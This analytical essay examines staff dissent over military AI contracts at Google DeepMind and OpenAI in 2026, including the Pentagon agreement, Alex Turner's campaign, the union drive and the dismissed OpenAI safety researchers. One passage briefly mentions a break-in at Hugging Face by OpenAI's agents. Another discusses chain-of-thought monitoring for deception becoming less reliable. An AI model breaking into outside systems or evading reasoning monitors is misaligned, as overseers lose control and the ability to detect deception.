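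When news of the likely deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter to Pichai opposing it. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total later reached about 1,000. The researcher also said that many staff still didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed.

In 2018, Diane Greene answered the Maven protest by stressing the limits on what the Pentagon would do with Google's technology. By 2026, management openly defended military work, telling staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and plans to continue. This made it much harder for employees to accuse management of inconsistency.

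Management also had practical reasons to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI off classified networks. Refusing also carried risks. In February, the Pentagon had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on a Friday to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It threatened to cancel a $200 million contract, label the company a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, if Anthropic refused.

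When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label, which it normally reserves for compromised foreign firms, and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court, and according to Turner a judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But Google's executives couldn't count on a court to protect their company, which had many government contracts and was fighting monopoly cases. They also had a deadline, because a Pentagon memo in January had given AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms.

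That is a serious case for signing, but it doesn't explain why Google stayed silent about the threat to Anthropic. Microsoft accepted similar terms but filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google did not file one, although Turner urged its lawyers to, arguing that the government could otherwise use the threat in every future negotiation with Google.

### The promises that remained

Dissenters at Google still had four texts to cite, including the one Google had withdrawn.

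| Promise | Who made it | What a dissenter could argue | What management could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's terms of sale (2014) | Google, to DeepMind's founders | Gemini is partly DeepMind's technology, and the terms barred military use | Employees are not parties to the terms |
| Autonomous weapons pledge (2018) | DeepMind, and several Google leaders personally | Supplying a military that wants such weapons, without a veto, supports them | The contract states that the AI is not intended for them |
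| The Exclusions (2018, removed in 2025) | Google | Google made the promise to end one protest and withdrew it when it became inconvenient | The company announced new principles before it signed |
| 2025 AI Principles | Google | Nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of uses that Google will never see | Google weighed the contract as a whole |

The terms of DeepMind's sale contained the broadest promise. Turner quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that under them "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." That would rule out the Pentagon agreement if it still applied to Gemini. But DeepMind's founders had obtained the promise, and Hassabis, the founder who still ran the lab, now thought the lab had to work with governments. Employees who quoted the terms were not parties to the contract, and Hassabis no longer wanted to enforce it.

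The pledge was narrower but harder for leaders to disown, because they had signed it in their own names. More than 5,000 people had promised not to take part in or support making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

Whether the agreement broke the pledge depends on what counts as support. A signatory could say that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. Turner replies that Google is supplying its best AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons and has given up the power to restrict its use. His argument is persuasive up to a point. Many companies sell general-purpose tools to armies without supporting every weapon the armies build, but few also promise to loosen the tool's safety settings on request. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini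 are still too slow and too large to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems. If Google did break the pledge, it was mostly through what it had made possible.

Turner wrote that people who signed the pledge should explain how staying at Google is consistent with it, say that they no longer stand by it, or leave.

His argument from the 2025 principles is also good. Those principles rest on weighing benefits against risks, but under "any lawful use" terms, Google can't know most of the uses in advance and may never hear about them afterwards. Management can still make an overall judgement about working with a democratic government, but that judgement is more about the customer than the technology.

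### Alex Turner's campaign

In January 2026 Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He first complained by emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the cloud chief, Thomas Kurian. He wrote about human rights, Google's reputation and how people would later judge the company, but did not mention the AI Principles. None of them replied.

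He turned his attention to the Pentagon talks when Anthropic received its ultimatum. On 26 February he asked colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel how they could "ensure our AI Principles hold firm" against pressure for offensive military use. The principles no longer ruled out weapons by then, but more than 125 people reacted to his message with a heart.

Turner did not expect a mass protest to work. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might listen to a few people it could not replace. Management could also weaken a large group by offering some of its senior members a bonus to stay, leaving the others unsure whether anyone would really go. So he concentrated on Dean, who was Google's 30th employee, co-led the Gemini project and had signed the pledge. Within a day or two, about 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition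 asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines".

In a footnote, the petitioners said many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world. To improve their chances, they had asked only for limits on surveillance of Americans. Turner later regretted this and thought they should not have given up part of what they wanted before negotiations began.

He had one partial success. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with other AI researchers at Google and OpenAI. The New York Times reported, in an article Turner quotes, that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. They remembered that Google had dropped Maven and worried that it might back out again. The 2018 protest was still affecting a customer's behaviour eight years later. But this probably also made it harder for Google to give in to staff, because it now had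 to convince the Pentagon that it was reliable.

Turner took holiday to write a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It set two standards for AI sold to governments. The first required appropriate human control over each use of force, and the second barred the use of AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. Both allowed missile defence and targeted intelligence work. Under the proposal, if a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos justifying each use before deciding.

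Turner also proposed a seven-person review body that the chief scientist would appoint. It would only advise, but an annual report to AI staff would disclose any case in which executives overruled it. To dissolve it, executives would have to give notice and reveal its outstanding findings. Turner designed these rules so that nobody could weaken the body as quietly as Google had weakened its principles. To make the plan acceptable, he gave the cloud division two seats and capped delays at ten days. An expert on military law called the proposal "actually pretty good".

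On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean, who did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed interested but said that an answer would take months. When he pressed the senior staff to tell Hassabis their view either way, they did not reply. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed.

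This is Turner's side of the story. He leaves out most private conversations and invites readers to discount his descriptions accordingly. He infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to resign. That is plausible but not certain, because Dean could have made the threat and still failed to win such terms. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but he hoped Google would then walk away.

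The campaign shows that even a well-prepared objection had little formal standing. Turner had expert advice, a text that DeepMind's chief executive wanted someone to assess, and colleagues who agreed with him, but no procedure required anyone to decide on his proposal before Google signed the contract. Google still had some internal review of military work. On 11 February it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report Turner quotes, although it officially blamed a lack of resources.

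### Three resignations

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. In July he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal. This was René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, who said management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left in August to start a company. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that nothing public connected it to the Pentagon. Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep Dean's team, which gives some support to Turner's view that Google valued such people highly.

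Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She was already troubled by Project Nimbus. The day after the Pentagon deal became known, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and in October she resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she told colleagues in a letter to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

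Liguori mentioned a "fantasy world" in which AI helps to clean up power grids and "benefit humanity", a phrase close to DeepMind's description of its mission. In the passages Biddle quotes, she says the promised good won't happen in the present world with this kind of AI, but she doesn't accuse Google of breaking a promise. Management can't answer her criticism by rewording a policy, though it can leave the criticism unanswered and still look consistent.

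### From quoted values to binding rights

Hassabis had by then given up on written guarantees himself. When DeepMind negotiated its relationship with Google, he had wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust. He later told his biographer, in remarks quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, that a governance board would probably make the wrong choice "when it came to the crunch". He also thought people who set firm limits years in advance will probably set the wrong ones. He preferred to earn trust inside Google and take part in the decision when a safety question came up.

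This is the most thoughtful case that anyone in Google's leadership made against specific commitments, and the history of the Exclusions partly supports it, since Google wrote them in 2018 and the technology has changed enormously since then. But Turner points out that executives involved in these decisions face the same pressure as a board and also have company shares and friendships to consider, and that Hassabis's involvement produced no binding limit in the Pentagon contract. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who stayed at DeepMind, reached the same conclusion in an essay called "Trust is not Governance". Neither can know whether the terms would have been even worse without Hassabis, as Turner admits.

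DeepMind's London staff tried to get a seat of their own. In early May members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the laboratory voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union on their behalf. Only union members voted, so the figure says little about the other staff. The members wrote to management on behalf of the CWU and a second union, Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the US Defense Department and the Israeli military. They also made three demands about how Google governs itself:

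- restoring the commitment on weapons and surveillance that Google had removed in 2025
- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds

The first demand is for Google to restore the deleted text, on the grounds that removing it broke a promise. The other two would matter more than the first if Google changed its mind again, because a company can delete a web page more easily than it can ignore a collective agreement. Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) attributes the union drive to widespread concern about the abandoned commitments. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an anonymous DeepMind employee adds a more ordinary reason for a union, which is to get assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

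On 19 May management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU said that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to staff on both sides and had "acted in good faith from the outset", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google also had to give unions somewhat more access that month. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

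The ballot had not taken place by 1 December. If more people vote yes than no, the unions will represent about 1,200 people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Earlier reports put the number at about 1,000. Organisers hoped that more than half of the office would vote.

Even if the unions won the ballot, they could bargain over Google's customers, including militaries, or an ethics body only if Google agreed. When the committee imposes recognition, British law normally requires an employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions could still raise the other subjects in formal talks and link them to matters that Google must discuss. American staff lack even that. They formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but Alphabet has never recognised it for collective bargaining, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to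 unionize over military AI concerns*.

A right to refuse would also be hard to use at a company whose main product serves everyone. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both hospitals and armies. The researcher who spoke to Nolan about the Pentagon deal said that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". Organisers have threatened "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. That suits a shared product better than refusing a single project, but management could reasonably object that it would harm every customer because of one contract.

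Staff also challenged the lifetime non-disparagement clause that many at DeepMind had signed. It goes further than confidentiality because it can cover opinions based entirely on public information. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) relays a Washington Post report that dozens of employees joined a discussion about the clause in autumn 2026 and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if Google could not enforce it.

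Google had promised not to enforce the clause against former employees and had already changed the contracts of new recruits. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), researchers wanted it to change the older contracts too. Even if Google never intends to use the clause, its promise is another voluntary statement, and these employees had seen Google withdraw one of those the year before. Changing the contracts would give them a commitment that management could not withdraw on its own.

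### The dismissed researchers at OpenAI

After April 2026, OpenAI's employees could quote Altman's new principles as well as the Charter. In October, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, relied on neither in their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote to these bodies "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", and said they had acted in line with the mission and with the working norms of the time.

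Their denials suggest the dispute was about how they handled information. Korbak and colleagues say they did not leak details of a new model design to The Information, a technology news site. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He says he made every effort to follow policies that the company was still writing. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang says she was authorised to access an executive's email for recruiting and asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

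OpenAI has an obvious interest in controlling who shares material about unreleased models and security incidents. Dismissing staff who break its rules on this, even those who believe in its mission, would not in itself conflict with that mission. The three researchers mainly complained that nobody could tell what the rules were, because conduct that was normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

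The dismissed researchers also quoted Altman's recent public promise, made on 12 September, that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They worried that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to limit METR's access. Anyone could check whether METR still had that access, so this promise was more useful to them than the Charter's general one to cooperate with other institutions.

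Their other request was that OpenAI not pursue designs that would reduce its models' "monitorability" while safety still depended on it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this text for signs of deception. The three said this check was becoming less reliable and quoted OpenAI's own research leadership in support.

The bodies they wrote to have some power. The Safety and Security Committee, for example, can stop a model's release. But the three researchers had already been dismissed and could only request a response. They ended by writing that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff had posted in 2023 while demanding Altman's return. It was a threat in 2023 because almost everyone was ready to leave, but the researchers could use it only as a reminder.

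Their colleagues had been organising too. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which popularised Wang's term "pacing". About twice as many had signed the November 2023 letter asking for their chief executive back, though the company was several times smaller then. But 394 is still a lot of signatures for a petition that, as its title suggests, was about the speed of the work that pays the signatories' salaries.

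### 2018 and 2026 compared

The Pentagon agreement resembles Maven closely enough to make a comparison worthwhile, although more than the published text had changed in between.

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000, about 5% of Alphabet's staff | About 600, later perhaps 1,000, well under 1% of a much larger company |
| Resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | Three publicly known by October |
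| What Google supplied | Software for analysing drone footage | General-purpose models for any lawful purpose |
| Rivals | Some did military work | At least five accepted similar terms, and the government punished the one that refused |
| Job market | Skilled AI staff were scarce | Layoffs across the industry, though companies still competed for top researchers |
| Internal forums | Open mailing lists and meetings | Fewer lists and no internal social network |
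| Texts staff could cite | A motto and a value about users' trust | The motto, the 2018 pledge, the terms of sale and the deleted Exclusions |
| Result | Google let the contract expire and wrote the Exclusions | Google kept the contract |

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed the job market and the loss of internal forums. She told Fortune that companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might replace engineers, and that Google had shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Both changes matter, but neither is a complete explanation. Turner collected 250 signatures in a day or two with the help of a surviving discussion channel. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition to Pichai with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff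 protections* (2026). So a large petition was still possible when the problem was widely known and threatened the signers' own jobs. Far fewer people knew about the classified contract, and those who did had reason to fear they would be the next to lose their jobs.

Programmers in general had also become easier to replace, while a handful of leading researchers were probably harder to replace than ever. This gave people like Dean more leverage and the typical signatory less, so dissent depended heavily on whether a few wealthy, senior people with long ties to the company would act.

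### How much the rewording explains

Google's staff won the Maven protest in 2018 without any specific commitment to quote. The Exclusions came out of that protest, so removing them left staff with roughly what they could quote when they signed the Maven letter, plus a pledge against autonomous weapons that DeepMind itself had signed. The removal therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two outcomes.

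OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its usage policies in January 2024 but left its Charter unchanged. The Charter did not stop it from signing its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026. Its staff and customers later got stronger terms on surveillance, but Altman's recent endorsement of Anthropic's limits and the threat of losing customers probably helped more than the Charter did.

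The Exclusions might not have covered the Google deal even if they had stayed in place, because Gemini is a general-purpose model. But they would have made the contract awkward to sign, because Google could hardly keep a promise not to deploy AI for certain uses after giving up any right to veto them. Management would have had to demand a veto, argue that the promise didn't apply, or delete it the same week it signed. Google instead deleted the promise in February 2025 and took the criticism then, when staff had no particular contract to organise against.

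The size of the stakes probably mattered more. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 objecting employees with a published promise to cite and a scarce labour market could cost their employer an expected $35 million. Those figures are invented and don't measure what Google faced. The Pentagon had threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and cut the company off from military contractors. If refusing costs that much, adding or removing a published promise is unlikely to change the decision.

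By early 2025, Google's leaders had decided that they wanted to do more national security work. That decision led them to drop the Exclusions and would have inclined them to sign in 2026 regardless of the wording on the website, so the rewording alone doesn't explain why they signed.

The rewording had a clearer effect on what staff asked for. In 2018 the Maven signatories wanted a written policy, and getting one seemed like a lasting victory. After 2025 Google staff could no longer think a policy was enough, so campaigning for another one was less attractive. DeepMind's union members still want the old commitment back, but they are also asking for an outside body to oversee it and a right to refuse the work if Google drops it again.
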